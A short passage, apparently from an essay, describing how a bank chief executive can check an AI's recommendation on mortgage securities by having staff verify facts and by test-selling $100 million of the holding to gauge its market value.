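The chief executive can learn more from the parts of the answer that his staff can check. He can ask the AI what facts would change its recommendation, then have his staff find out how many of the mortgages are subprime and who could demand cash from the bank if prices fell. He can also order the trading desk to sell $100 million of the securities to an outside buyer. If the best offer is 90 cents on the dollar, he knows, without having to trust the VaR report or the AI, that the whole holding is probably worth at least $4 billion less than its face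 value.
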